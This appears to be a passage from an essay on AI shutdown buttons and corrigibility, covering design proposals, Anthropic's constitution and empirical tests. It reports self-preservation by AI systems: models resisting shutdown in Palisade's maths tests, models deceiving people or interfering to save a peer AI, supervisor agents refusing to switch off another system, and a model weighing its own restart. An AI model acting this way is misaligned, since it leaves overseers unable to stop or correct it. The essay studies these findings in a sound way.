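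Thorstad adds that an AI may stop out of respect for what people want, whatever it thinks of their reasons. People who predict catastrophe have to assume an AI so confused about human preferences, or so indifferent to them, that it ignores an emphatic warning. Thorstad thinks they have not defended this assumption well enough. They may not have shown that such an AI is likely, but Carey's argument requires only a modest chance of one, because the button is meant for that case.

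### Stopping on command

If an AI stops only when persuaded, its overseers can only make suggestions. It will stop for honest mistakes that it can recognise once someone points them out, but not when its mistake also makes the overseer look wrong to the AI. To cover those cases, the AI has to stop on command, even when it believes the order is a mistake.

Sometimes the AI will be right. If p is 0.1%, as the AI estimates, obeying the weak judge loses 1.35 units per course on average. If p is 2%, as the designers estimate, ignoring her loses 1.53. If these are the only possibilities, obeying her is the better policy when the designers' figure has more than a 47% chance of being correct. With a judge this weak, designers who trust the AI's estimates more than their own have a reasonable argument against making it obey.

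The designers have almost no reason not to make the AI obey the overseer who acts only on flagrant signs. Her button is worth 0.97 if the designers are right and 0.02 if the AI is right, so obeying her is worthwhile either way. Making stops easy to lift has a similar effect. If each needless stop by the weak judge lost 3 units instead of 30, the weak judge's button would break even at 0.1%.

When an AI is supposed to stop on every valid order, a refusal is another obvious sign that something has gone wrong, and its overseers can recognize it without understanding the AI's reasons. If designers let the AI weigh each order on its merits, a refusal might mean that the AI is dangerous or that the overseer is mistaken, and a poor judge would struggle to tell which.

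Designers have found it hard to build an AI that stops on command and otherwise works normally. Carey considers rewarding the AI for shutting down. If the reward is large, the AI shuts down even when nothing is wrong. If the reward exactly makes up for what the AI loses by stopping, the AI has no reason to resist an order, but it may still avoid the button for some trivial gain. Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and that overrides everything else. The module should work even if they have made serious mistakes elsewhere, but the rest of the system must have no reason to remove it.

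*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks the AI's goals instead. Deferring to the human comes first, followed by keeping the switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects. The AI's ordinary task comes last, so no amount of success at it can justify a refusal to wait. The paper proves that such an AI always waits for the human in a single round of the game, whatever each side knows and however often she makes mistakes. That removes the problem found by Garber and colleagues. But the proof assumes the AI already has these goals in this order, or a close approximation to them, and developers would still have to build them into a real system.

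Other researchers try to make the AI indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad discusses experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which simple agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that makes the game last longer. After training, the agents collected coins efficiently in whatever time they had, but chose between short and long games roughly at random. An agent like this has no motive to avoid a stop. Thorstad objects that it is less useful, because it passes up chances to do more good by running longer.

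### Anthropic's rule for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, favors stopping on command. Claude may refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, and it may argue against a stop through legitimate channels. But if someone with the proper authority tries to halt one of its actions or pause the model altogether, Claude should not use illegitimate means to prevent them, such as lying, sabotage or trying to copy itself out of Anthropic's control.

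Anthropic asks Claude to put this kind of safety above even its own ethical judgement during the current period of AI development. The company's reason is that current models can do harm because of mistaken beliefs, flawed values or a limited understanding of the situation, not that safety ultimately matters more than ethics. This puts Carey's argument into practice, since a model with flawed values can't be relied on to notice them when someone tells it to stop.

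The rule depends on the overseer's authority, not on how well she judges. This is easier to accept for a stop than for other orders. Someone who can make an AI do anything can cause great harm through foolishness or malice, while someone who can only halt it mostly deprives people of its help. A developer can therefore let a model refuse an order to act and still require it to accept a stop from the same person. A mistaken stop does little harm as long as people don't depend on the model and someone can restart it later.

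A written rule describes the behaviour Anthropic is aiming for, but only tests can show how models respond when someone tries to stop them.

### Tests of real models

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI, ran the best-known tests. As Thorstad describes them, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models maths problems to solve. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer more problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

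Telling the models to allow the shutdown made a large difference. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers made clear that the order applied even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only when they said the order took priority over any other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation. The researchers recreated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied what they told the model, running each version 1,000 times. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, which is a stricter standard than Palisade's, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

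| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked every time on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model. DeepMind's researchers concluded that the models were confused about which of two instructions mattered more and were trying to finish the maths. If the models had been trying to survive, they should have resisted when told that a replacement was coming. The researchers see a real risk of accidents from unclear instructions, but little evidence that models are pursuing aims of their own.

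The models may also not have treated the threat as real. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply under the original instructions, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Gemini failed in fewer runs after a warning, but its output raised this possibility in 89% of those failures.

A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that the experiment supports the original worry. A model reasoned that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task and acted on that, as safety researchers have long predicted. Clear instructions outweighed the reasoning this time, but developers can't write an instruction for every harmful thing that might help an AI finish a task. Another commenter replies that wanting to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency to stay switched on, and that the tests provide no evidence of that tendency.

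The motive matters less to an overseer than the result, because a model that resists a stop only to finish some maths problems can obstruct her as effectively as one with another motive. But the motive affects the remedy. If confusion causes the resistance, developers can remove most of it by training and instructing models to prioritise a stop order over any task. They could not expect the same result with an AI that understood the order perfectly and disagreed with it.

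Thorstad cautions against reading too much into Palisade's results because they come from one kind of task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and because the stubborn resistance came mostly from a single model. The tests are also limited as evidence about a stop button held by a poor judge, because neither team varied how competent the person giving the order seemed. All the models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

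Some newer experiments test whether models will protect each other. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task that would lead to shutting down another AI. All seven acted to preserve it, in some cases by deceiving people or interfering with the shutdown. Unclear priorities may explain less of this behavior. Another Fortune article (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, whose team ran the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments, said their prompts contained no such language.

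Researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford gave AI agents the job of supervising another system and switching it off if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), which relies on a report in the German newspaper Bild. Some gave ethical reasons, and one compared switching off the other system to murder if its memory would be lost. Such rates can change greatly with the wording of the instructions, as they did in DeepMind's tests, so the figure is a poor guide to how often agents would do this in real use. It is still a warning to overseers who plan to make up for their own ignorance by having one AI watch another, because the watching AI may recognise the danger and still not press the button.

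There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, and the behavior it shows is milder. In autumn 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model working as a researcher's assistant had learned from a Slack conversation that a system update would shut it down. The model considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It saved notes for a handover, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new system.

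Nobody had ordered this model to stop because of something it was doing, and a human assistant who prepared for an office move in the same way would seem conscientious. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the behaviour did not amount to misalignment, but that a model which thinks about shutdowns and prepares for them could make other incidents more serious. If one of the agents that broke into Hugging Face had done the same, OpenAI's staff might have halted the test and found the agent running somewhere else.
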